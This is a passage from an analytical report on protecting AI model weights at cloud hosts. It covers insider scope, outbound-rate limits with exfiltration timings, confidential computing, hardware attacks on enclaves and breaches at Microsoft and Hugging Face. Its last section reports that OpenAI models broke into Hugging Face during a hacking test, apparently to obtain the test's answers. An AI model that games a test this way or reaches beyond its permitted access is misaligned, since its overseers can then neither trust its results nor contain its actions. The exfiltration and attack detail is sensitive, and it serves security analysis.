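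All ten controls in the table restrict Anthropic's own staff or someone who has broken into Anthropic's accounts, and none restricts a host's technician who works on the systems underneath those accounts. Anthropic relies on the equivalent controls it requires of partners to restrict that technician. Besides the measures described earlier, these include multi-factor authentication, role-based access, checks that nobody has altered the software, logical separation from other customers, and approval before anyone gets access to a deployed model.

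Anthropic's 2025 report lists attacks on cloud providers as a kind of supply-chain attack, alongside tampering with software libraries. But that category describes outsiders who compromise a supplier, and the report does not discuss a supplier that attacks its own customer. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that some controls still had exceptions and bypasses, which it was working to reduce.

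### How long a copy takes at a capped rate

Limits on outgoing data are the control that Anthropic considers most unusual. They exploit the size of the file. The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the rate at which data can leave:

time = size ÷ rate

Anthropic calls its weights "multi-terabyte" and does not publish its limits, so the figures below are only illustrative. They are for a 2-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) and a copy compressed to four bits per weight, which is a quarter of that size.

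| Total outgoing rate | Full copy (2 TB) | Compressed copy (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

At the fastest rate, the theft could be over before anyone had read the alert. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would take 108 gigabytes in a day, about 22 per cent of the compressed copy. RAND thinks a quarter of a model might be dangerous by itself in some cases, so even with a 10-megabit limit the security team would have only about a day to cut the connection.

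A limit on outgoing data can be fairly tight because answers are small. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a server that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about a third of a megabit a second, before overheads. But a popular model runs on many servers. If 100 of them hold the same weights and each has a limit of 1 megabit a second, a thief who controls them all can take a different piece from each and have the compressed copy in 11 hours instead of 46 days. The limit therefore has to apply to the total traffic leaving an environment. With three hosts, Anthropic would need to add up traffic across three companies' networks to catch a thief who had broken into all of them, though breaking into one would be enough to steal the weights.

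In 2025 Anthropic expected eventually to limit outbound data rates enough to make it very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before being detected, even if the thief had otherwise badly compromised its systems. It also thought it might one day have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

None of this would hinder the team in Habryka's scenario. If its members could read the weights on a machine, they could copy them to a drive on site. Writing 2 terabytes to a drive at 500 megabytes a second would take 67 minutes, and no data would cross the network that Anthropic monitors.

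### Version 3 and the Risk Reports

Three months after the dispute, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report describing its safeguards every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. The new policy covers all models in the February report, including those released under earlier versions. Anthropic has therefore withdrawn the promise that Habryka accused it of breaking.

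The rewrite did not include the clarification that Karnofsky had said he would argue for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, does not define "insider" and has no clause on third-party environments. Anthropic had come to see lists of specific controls as too rigid, and it dropped the old standard's criteria along with the clause. It now promises instead to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, and links to its May 2025 announcement. The protections it reported then included the equivalent controls required of partners, so the promise arguably still covers them, but readers have to piece this together from separate documents.

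The later revisions dealt with other subjects:

- **3.1 (April 2026)** clarified the threshold for automated AI research.
- **3.2 (April)** let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on the policy, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.
- **3.3 (May)** revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
- **3.4 (July)** changed the research threshold again and limited the fully unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees, where all staff with regular clearance had been entitled to them. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts something from the public version.

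Two passages in version 3.4 bear on hosts, both in recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or automate AI research, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service can provide the isolated storage SL4 requires, so developers that followed the recommendation would probably have to change how they use Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

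The other passage says that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft were under such a regime, a developer could openly exclude their espionage teams from its claim and cite the regime as the reason, but no such regime exists yet. The recommendations also mention "malicious employees and other insiders", which implies that some insiders are not employees, but the measures that follow refer only to employees and contractors.

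The scope wording moved into the Risk Reports. In February, Anthropic said its programme protects ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, including those engaged in corporate espionage, but that sophisticated insiders remain out of scope. It repeated the old definition of an insider, based on access to systems that process the weights, rather than adopting Karnofsky's narrower one, based on authorised access to the weights. It did not say whether a host's staff can be insiders. The literal wording still had the ambiguity that Habryka had complained about.

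Anthropic changed its reason for the exclusion. In May 2025 it argued that the models did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The new reason is more candid but also more worrying, because a risk that the developer cannot yet handle grows as its models become more capable.

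The February report also lists copies of Claude that had barely come up in the dispute. Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks, and Anthropic did not monitor their use of it. These copies are kept in much more closely guarded places than the ordinary data centres in Habryka's argument, although the host is the same company.

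Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes its appendix on weight security. The scope was much the same, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage but excluding sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop the excluded attackers.

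By this account, Anthropic also expected the weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It was adding computing capacity from providers whose security varied in maturity, which created more places to attack. Motivated attackers were improving faster than its defences. And stricter customer checks and measures against imitation were closing off other ways to get at its models' abilities, which made stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

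Anthropic has come closest to conceding part of Habryka's case in its remark about uneven providers. By the weakest-branch principle, its claim is only as strong as the security of the least mature provider that holds a full copy of the weights. Clinton had said that ASL-3 applies at every host, which can be true even if some hosts implement it better than others. Anthropic has not published which providers it considers less mature or whether it keeps its most capable models away from them.

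The August report listed the same kinds of controls as the February one, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. There are good security reasons not to publish a list of weaknesses, but outsiders now know that most of the controls have some limitation and cannot tell whether it affects the hosts. An outside reviewer could have read the caveats and assessed how serious they were. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request such a review and had not done so. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, values the new reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

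### Developers with their own data centres

When Google runs its Gemini models in its own data centres, there is no dispute over who is an insider. The technicians who can open the machines work for Google, so they are insiders under any definition, and Google can vet, monitor and dismiss them directly. They could still steal the weights, but Google has not delegated any claim to a partner and has no partner contract to interpret. Google loses this advantage when it installs Gemini in a customer's building, where it relies on hardware to keep the customer's staff out.

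OpenAI's situation is closer to Anthropic's. It has named Microsoft as its technology partner when describing how it protects its weights, and Microsoft develops competing models. If OpenAI claimed protection against corporate espionage but excluded insiders, it would have to specify whether Microsoft's administrators and executives counted as insiders.

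## Amazon's Nitro System and confidential computing: can a host be locked out?

If a cloud host's staff could not read the weights at all, it would matter much less who counts as an insider there. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, claims to have built its servers this way, using its Nitro System. The public evidence that Nitro can keep out an administrator working at a keyboard is fairly good, but there is much weaker evidence that it can stop a team that can open the machine, especially if Amazon's own management sent the team.

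### How Nitro keeps administrators out

A cloud host rents out virtual machines, which share one physical server but behave like separate computers. A program called the hypervisor divides the server among them and keeps them apart. In the classic design, the host's software for networking, storage, monitoring and management runs on the same server. The host's administrators log in to this software to fix problems, and from there they can usually read the memory of any customer's virtual machine on it.

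AWS moved that software onto separate hardware. Two AWS employees describe the change in a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. AWS first moved networking to a custom card, to free more of each server for customers. It then moved storage, and finally monitoring, management and security. That left only the customers' virtual machines and a very small hypervisor on the server. The hypervisor has no login and no command line. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, if the start-up checks find unauthorised changes to the system's software, the remaining data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service.

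AWS uses "no operator access" to mean that nobody can log in to the server, read the memory of a customer's machine or read data on encrypted storage. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of administrative commands, which require authorisation, are logged and give no access to customer data. Because of these limits, engineers can't always investigate a fault on the server where it happened, and in rare cases they have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. AWS has also written the restriction into its service terms, so breaking it would be a breach of contract.

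"Operator" can mean Amazon's staff or the customer's. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* uses "zero operator access" for a system that shuts out only Amazon's staff, and one speaker in the talk does the same. The other speaker suggests in closing that "zero" means shutting out the customer's own staff as well. Nitro by itself does not stop a customer's employees from logging in to machines the customer rents.

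This matters for Claude because Amazon also sells it through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. If an Amazon team runs the Bedrock machines, that team may be the "customer" that Nitro lets in. Amazon says its newer Bedrock engine, Mantle, shuts out Amazon's operators too, but the share of Claude's traffic that runs on Mantle is not public.

### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022 AWS hired the British security company NCC Group to review Nitro's design, and Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, announced the result the following May. The full report, which Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, present in French, finds no gaps in the design that would undermine AWS's claims. There were seven claims, which Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, gives in English. In short:

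- No employee can log in to the server.
- No administrative command can reach customer content on it.
- No employee can read customer content on the server's own storage or on encrypted network storage.
- No employee can read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- Administrative commands always require authentication and authorisation.
- AWS always logs them.
- Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

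NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design and did not test running machines. Redford and Kuan interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, read internal documents that stayed on an AWS system, and viewed other material by screen-sharing. They write that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the real machines match the design, so their conclusion assumes both.

| Part of the system | Did NCC Group examine it? |
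|---|---|
| Administrative commands, and the staff who may use them | Yes, through interviews and documents |
| How AWS develops and deploys Nitro software | Yes, in the same way |
| The code of the hypervisor, firmware and card software | No |
| The Nitro cards themselves | No |
| Building security, and attackers with physical access | No |
| AI accelerators, the chips that run large models | The report does not mention them |

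Liguori, an AWS vice-president, says the result affirms AWS's claims, which is fair for claims about a design. Others have used it to support broader claims. In the dispute over Claude, one commenter cited the review while arguing that physical access to a data hall does not let anyone get around a competent host's controls, a question Redford and Kuan had left out.

They also give no assurance about later changes that AWS chooses or is compelled to make. This matters for Oliver Habryka's scenario, in which an executive at a host orders the theft. Redford and Kuan are confident that AWS's development and approval procedures would stop a malicious operator or Nitro developer from adding unauthorised functions to the system. But a new administrative command ordered by the executive would be authorised. The engineers could refuse or talk to the press, which is a real but non-technical obstacle.

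AWS has since filled part of the gap in the code. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a new hypervisor component that alone controls access to customers' data. AWS has produced a computer-checked proof that this component lets no unauthorised party read or alter a virtual machine's private data. AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine* puts the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines, while Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, gives 330,000.

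The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware works correctly, so it does not cover a device attached to the memory. The component became available in 2026 on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Saidi does not mention the servers that matter most for weights, which are those with graphics processors (GPUs) or Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

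### Confidential inference, step by step

Nitro alone requires a customer to take Amazon's word for what is running on the server. Confidential computing replaces some of that trust with evidence produced by the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a developer could run a model this way on a host it does not trust. (Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.)

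The weights can't stay encrypted the whole time. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet practical for large models. The design therefore confines the readable weights to a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, whose memory even the server's operating system cannot read. It works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays inside a key service. The encrypted weights can now sit in ordinary cloud storage.
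2. Someone builds a small program that loads a model and runs it. It contains no secrets, so the developer and the host can both inspect it. The build also produces a hash, a short string that would change if anyone altered the program.
3. The host starts the program in an enclave. The hardware seals off the enclave's memory and disables debugging tools.
4. The hardware computes the hash of what it has actually loaded and signs it in an attestation document. The document also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated.
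5. The key service checks that the signature is genuine and that the hash matches the one from the build. If both checks pass, it encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The host carries this message but cannot read it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights in its own memory.
7. The weights pass to the accelerator, which does most of the model's arithmetic and returns the answer.

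The last step is the most awkward because the accelerator is a separate device. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, can act as enclaves themselves. Such an accelerator can obtain the data key after its own attestation, and the main processor then only passes along encrypted data. Alternatively, the main processor can decrypt the weights in its own enclave and re-encrypt them for the accelerator. If the accelerator lacks these features, the host can attach it to the main processor's enclave, but the weights then cross the link unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not airtight.

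They also leave out the connections between accelerators, which matter a lot for large models. A 2-terabyte model would need at least 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and data would flow constantly among them.

Whether a host can be locked out depends largely on who runs the key service. Using the host's own service is most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the host then "essentially has access to it" and could bypass the rules. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account at the host could also edit the rules and decrypt the weights. Running the service on the developer's own machines removes these risks, but the developer must then build it securely and check attestations correctly, which is difficult. A third option is to generate and keep the key inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to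 stop state-backed attackers, as effectively requiring this. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

The developer also has to keep the key service's rules up to date. Suppose the developer retires a loading program because of a security flaw but forgets to remove the program's hash from the approved list. An attacker can then start the old version, which still passes attestation, and use the flaw to take the weights.

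AWS sells a version of this system. Its older product, Nitro Enclaves, uses only the main processor and memory and has no storage or outside network connection, so it is a poor fit for large models. In 2025 AWS launched EC2 Instance Attestation, which extends the same checks to whole virtual machines, including those with GPUs or Trainium2 chips. In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, the speakers advise customers to leave the login software out of the machine. AWS's key service can then release the key only to a machine whose measurements match the approved version, which also locks out the customer's own staff.

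### Who still has to be trusted

Confidential computing reduces the number of people who can read the weights, but the developer still depends on several other parties:

- The chip maker, whose keys stand behind the attestation. If those keys leak, or the chip has a flaw, an attacker can forge the document.
- The accelerator's maker, because a debugging feature left open on the accelerator could expose the weights there.
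- Whoever builds the loading program. A dishonest builder could add code that sends the weights out. The others can guard against this by building the same source code themselves and comparing the results, if the build is fully reproducible.
- The suppliers of the compiler and the software libraries, since an attacker who broke into one of them could plant the same kind of code.
- Anyone who can edit the key service's rules, because that person can approve a different program.
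- The developer itself, which probably has unencrypted copies left over from training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying these once the encrypted version is ready, or doing the training inside an enclave.

Amazon fills several of these roles on AWS. It runs the building, designs the Nitro hardware, signs the attestation and often operates the key service. In *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), written for engineers who build on enclaves, the security company Trail of Bits advises users to plan for AWS being "a centralized point of trust". Wilson, an AWS vice-president, likewise told a 2026 conference that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

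Nitro's attestation is good evidence that the right software is running if Amazon is honest, but it offers little protection against Amazon as a company. Attestation from Intel, AMD or Nvidia protects better against the host, which would need the chip maker's help or a signing key stolen from one of the chips to forge it.

### The hardware attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three ways to defeat memory encryption on servers. Each uses a small device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard.

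| Attack | Memory it works on | Equipment cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 (older servers) | About $50 | Contents of protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key from an Intel chip |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (current servers) | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and keys from AMD's protected environment |

*TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is the most serious of the three because it works on current servers. The attacker needs physical access and control of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls the attack low-cost and low-complexity and says it takes three minutes. The researchers bought their equipment second-hand and think hobbyists could do the same.

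A stolen attestation key can do damage beyond the machine it came from. The thief can sign false attestation documents, and a key service that trusts those documents will send the data key to an unprotected computer. The researchers demonstrated part of this by running GPU work outside any enclave and still passing Nvidia's attestation, as SecurityWeek also reports. A developer could limit the damage by accepting attestations only from a list of known machines, but a dishonest host could tamper with a machine on the list.

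The researchers did not read weights out of an accelerator. Accelerators like the H100 keep a model in memory inside the chip's package, which has no slot for a device of this kind. Intel (2025) also says the method works on low-entropy data, meaning data with few likely values, and a model's weights are not low-entropy. But a thief who can forge an attestation gets the key to the weights, so they don't need to read the weights from memory.

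The chip makers do not plan to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation because AMD considers physical attacks outside the product's scope. Intel took the same position on all three attacks. The chip makers are open about this exclusion, which is like the ones developers use, but it means a developer can't rely on these products for protection against a host that tampers with its own machines. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 call for enclaves that protect against physical attacks, so these Intel and AMD products fall short by their makers' own account.

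These results concern Intel, AMD and Nvidia rather than Nitro, whose attestation comes from Amazon's own hardware. Nitro's absence from the results is only weak evidence that it is stronger, because anyone can buy a used Intel server and take it apart, while Amazon doesn't sell Nitro servers, though it installs some on customers' premises. AWS offers memory encryption as an extra defence against physical attacks at the memory interface, where the three attacks took place.

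### Nearness to a machine and access to its data

Cloud engineers object that critics confuse physical access to a server with access to its data. A technician at the rack has no way to log in, and the drives are encrypted. Reaching the rack is also hard. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes guards, video surveillance and biometric checks, and staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the data centre floor. AWS logs and audits every entry and gives access only to people whose work requires it.

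One participant in the dispute over Claude pressed Habryka on this point. This person understood that the weights run inside a locked-down environment that receives keys only when it needs them, and noted that the same cloud companies host Top Secret work for the US government and presumably know how to handle disloyal staff. The participant accepted that the security depends on trusting the hosts, but argued that other safeguards make up for this and that Habryka would have to name an attack they fail to stop.

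Habryka answered that an executive could order the theft and have it carried out by tampering with a server's hardware while it runs the model. He said nobody he had talked to in computer security thought memory in a normal cloud data centre was safe from the executives who run it. He offered to bet at two-to-one odds on what an independent expert would conclude. He accepted that the Top Secret sites might be secure enough, but he understood Claude's weights to be in ordinary data centres as well.

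The two sides are mostly describing different attackers. A technician acting alone would have to find a server that holds the weights, attach a device to it unnoticed and, for an attack like TEE.fail, also gain control of software that Nitro is built to keep staff out of. AWS's safeguards probably stop nearly all such technicians. A team acting on an executive's orders would not face most of these obstacles, because the guards, cameras and entry logs belong to the company that sent it.

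The critics therefore have the stronger argument about Amazon as a company, and the 2025 attacks strengthened it further by showing how cheap the equipment for an attack can be. But nobody has published an attack that extracts a frontier model from a Nitro server, and a team of this kind would still need skilled people willing to commit a serious crime and keep quiet about it. A developer can reasonably cite Nitro to support a claim about rogue employees at Amazon. To support a claim that covers Amazon's management, the developer needs either hardware that resists physical attack or an argument that management would not try to extract the model.

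### What runs today on GPUs, Trainium and TPUs

Lockwood notes that Anthropic serves its models on Nvidia GPUs and on AI chips designed by Amazon (Trainium) and Google (TPUs). These chips differ in the protection they offer, and a protection that is available may not be used for Claude.

Nvidia has built confidential computing into its data-centre GPUs since the H100, but the links between GPUs are harder to protect. TechVerda's *Nvidia's Rubin* (2026) reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia unveiled in January 2026, encrypts every connection in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and calls it the first platform to provide confidential computing for a whole rack. If so, developers with models on older racks may have gaps in their protection until they replace the hardware.

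In April 2024, after the NCC Group review, AWS said it would offer an encrypted path for sensitive data to Trainium2 accelerators and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. AWSInsider (2024) quotes its promise that Amazon's operators could not access the data at any point along that path. In 2025 AWS launched one part of this plan, an attestation service that requires a machine to prove what it is running before it receives a key. The service treats the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected area. AWS has not made clear whether the link to the accelerator is also encrypted on every type of server.

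In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on TPUs inside enclaves so that Google cannot read users' data. A system like this could also protect weights, but that is not its stated purpose, and Private AI Compute covers Google's own models. How Google protects Claude's weights on TPUs is not public.

Anthropic does not appear to have said whether it runs Claude in enclaves on any of these chips. Its paper with Pattern Labs describes design principles, not a working system, and confidential computing is not among the ten notable controls in its February 2026 Risk Report. The company keeps many details of its security private, so some of its machines may use confidential computing anyway. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts, with about 70 per cent confidence, that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services by mid-2027 that decrypt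 users' queries only inside a protected boundary. The same boundary could hold the weights, and a thief would then have to break the protections that guard the queries to steal them.

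## Intrusions at Microsoft: when the host itself is breached

Outsiders can breach a cloud host even if all its staff are honest. Microsoft, one of the three cloud companies that offer Claude, suffered two serious intrusions in under a year by groups linked to foreign governments. The intruders breached email and identity systems, and nobody has reported that they stole model weights. The intrusions still matter for weight security because a developer that stores weights in a cloud relies on the same kind of login system to keep intruders out.

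The fullest account of the first intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

### One key for any mailbox

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators tie to China, began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The group had one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it did not need anyone's password.

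When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system checks the password and any second factor, then issues a token, a short record that identifies the person. The system signs the token with a secret key. A service such as a mail server checks the signature and lets the person in, often without confirming with the identity system that it issued the token. Anyone who holds the signing key can therefore forge a token in another person's name.

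Microsoft runs separate identity systems for consumers and for organisations. The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to the consumer system, so it should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But at customers' request, Microsoft had created a single place where software could look up the valid keys of both systems, and it had not adequately updated the code that had to tell the two kinds of key apart. As a result, Exchange Online accepted a token for a government employee that was signed with a consumer key, and the stolen key could open essentially any Exchange Online account.

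Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, two years before the intrusion, but ran into technical problems. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and stopped entirely in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process. It had no alarm to warn staff that old keys were still active.

Storm-0558 used the key to get into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the group limited its use of the key to avoid detection, so the number of victims is a poor measure of how many it could have reached. The board says the key could also have opened other Microsoft applications, and other companies' applications that trusted Microsoft's logins, but Microsoft is confident that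 the group used it only on Exchange Online.

### The customer that noticed

The State Department's security team found the breach, not Microsoft. On 15 June 2023 the team noticed unusual access to the department's mail systems, and the next day a rule the team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule compared the applications opening mailboxes with those that normally opened them. It had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the team investigated and called Microsoft.

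The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Few, if any, other victims had bought that licence, and Microsoft could not give them records it had never collected. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but logs obtained later showed that they had had access since 6 June.

Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or infected someone's device, and took ten days to work out that the group was forging tokens. It then cancelled the key and cleared the credentials derived from it. By then the group had been reading some mailboxes for at least six weeks. It may have been reading them for longer, but the usual logs went back only 30 days.

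How the group got the key is still unknown. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it told customers that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. A developer that used the September explanation in its assurance case would have relied for six months on a claim Microsoft knew it could not support.

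### What the board concluded

The board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Any of several ordinary measures would have stopped the group or limited the damage. Microsoft could have retired the key on time or set up alerts for ageing keys. A correct check on tokens would have confined the group to consumer accounts. Microsoft could also have looked for tokens that its own software would not have produced.

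The board also criticised how Microsoft absorbed Affirmed Networks, a company it had bought. Storm-0558 had compromised an Affirmed engineer's computer, apparently before the sale. Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network, and the group was inside that network between April and August 2021, looking for information about identity systems. Microsoft suspects a link to the key but has no direct evidence of one. As in the break-in at Okta, which started at one of Okta's vendors, customers had no reason to know that the smaller company existed.

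In Microsoft's defence, Storm-0558 is a skilled group that has been active for more than 20 years, and the board accepted that any one of the failings might be understandable by itself. But investigators link the same group to a 2009 campaign against Google and many other companies. The other large hosts had responded to that campaign by redesigning their identity systems:

- Google records as many of its tokens as it can in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching entry. It also replaces keys automatically where possible.
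- Amazon gives each customer's users their own keys, and each signature authorises one specific request.
- Oracle requires each customer to have a separate pair of keys.

The board took these descriptions from the companies themselves. If they are accurate, someone who stole one key from Amazon or Oracle could reach far fewer customers than Storm-0558 could.

Microsoft disclosed the second intrusion in January 2024, while the board was still at work. A group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had got into highly sensitive corporate email accounts. Nearly two months later, Microsoft added that the group had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The board did not investigate this intrusion but counted it as further evidence that Microsoft had not fixed its weaknesses. Such an intrusion could be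 a first step towards weights, because stolen source code can help an attacker find flaws in a host's software, and email between a host and its customers may contain passwords.

### From mailboxes to model weights

The board's findings don't show that the 2016 key would have opened the storage service or the controls for rented machines, where a developer's weights would be. A similar failure in the login system for those services could be much worse for a developer, depending on what the forged login was allowed to do.

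The table compares a thief who can forge one employee's login with a thief who can forge any login at the host, including administrators'. It assumes the employee has permission to read the weights, and it is based on how these controls usually work in a rented cloud.

| Barrier | One employee's login | Any login at the host |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | No help, because the token shows that the login is complete | No help |
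| Storage encrypted with keys that the host manages | No help, because the service decrypts files for authorised users | No help |
| Approval by a second person | Holds | Fails if approvals use the same login system |
| Access only from approved network locations | Holds unless the thief gets into one of them | An administrator can change the rule |
| Limit on outgoing data | Slows the thief | An administrator may be able to lift it |
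| Weights encrypted with a key kept outside the host | Holds if the key service has a separate login | The stored file stays unreadable, but machines running the model hold decrypted weights |
| Network with no outside connection | Holds against a remote thief | Holds against a remote thief |

The failure of two-person approval is the most damaging, because a thief with a signing key can forge a second token in the approver's name. A developer can prevent this by having the approver sign each request with a physical device and having the developer's own system check the signature.

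An encryption key kept outside the host gives stored copies similar protection. Machines running the model need the hardware protections that are also meant to keep out a host's own administrators. An intruder who breached Microsoft's login system would not gain access to copies at another cloud company or at a laboratory like Los Alamos, because that system does not control them.

Weights are harder to remove unnoticed than email because they are much larger. If the State Department's 60,000 emails averaged 100 kilobytes, they would total 6 gigabytes, about 0.3 per cent of a 2-terabyte model. But Storm-0558 had access for six weeks, long enough to copy that model twice even through a connection limited to 10 megabits a second. A limit on outgoing data therefore helps little unless somebody notices the theft in time.

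A developer could notice an intruder more easily than the State Department could, because only a few programs and people should ever open a weights file, while thousands of people read email in unpredictable ways. A rule like Big Yellow Taxi would therefore raise few false alarms if it monitored access to weights. It would still need logs from the host, and an intruder working below the developer's account might not appear in the logs that customers normally get. The board recommended that hosts record all access to customers' data, including access by the hosts themselves, and give customers those records for free.

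### Microsoft's reforms

Microsoft had announced a reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the board reported. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025), the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into the initiative.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly there and twelve with significant progress. By Microsoft's own count, most of these objectives were still unfinished after more than two and a half years. One would expect a programme this large to take years, but a developer can't yet cite it as complete. The report also describes new hardware for guarding cryptographic keys in cloud and AI systems, which addresses the kind of weakness that Storm-0558 exploited.

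There are few independent assessments, and most are early. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, writes that he has seen significant effort by Microsoft to remove outdated technology and improve its basic security. He sat on the board, so his approval carries some weight. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a sceptical commentary, rejects Microsoft's claim that this is the largest security engineering effort in history. It points out that Microsoft halted development of its main products for an earlier security drive in 2002 but did not do so this time. The board had similarly suggested that Microsoft consider prioritising security work over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements.

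The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so the same people have not been able to return to the subject. Outside researchers have continued to test Microsoft's systems, and in July 2025 one of them, Dirk-jan Mollema, reported a flaw in Entra, Microsoft's identity system for organisations. An old interface failed to check which customer a certain kind of internal token came from, so an attacker could have acted as an administrator at almost any organisation using Entra. Such an administrator can take control of the organisation's rented machines and storage, which the 2016 key is not known to have allowed. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. The quick fix is encouraging, but the mistake was similar to the one that had let Storm-0558 in two years earlier.

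### Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face, the site where Miqu appeared, stores model files for a very large number of developers. Many of these files are public, but some are private or gated. In 2024, Hugging Face found intruders in the part of its site that runs users' demonstration apps. Gülen (2024) reported in *It’s official, HuggingFace was hacked* that they could access members' authentication secrets there.

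In July 2026 Hugging Face suffered a much deeper breach. OpenAI (2026) found that its own models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability, apparently to get the test's answers. A malicious dataset first made one of Hugging Face's processing machines run the intruder's code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal groups of machines over a weekend.

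No weights are known to have left Hugging Face. In its first notice, on 16 July, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still assessing whether customers' data was affected. It had found no tampering with public models, but that finding doesn't cover private models or copying, which leaves a file unchanged. Hugging Face later identified the customer content involved as five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test.

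Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the breach went beyond those five datasets. The intruder also reached an internal database, service credentials, secrets, production machines and a few source-code repositories. Such access might have offered a route to private model files. If it did, the weights were safe mainly because the intruder was looking for something else.

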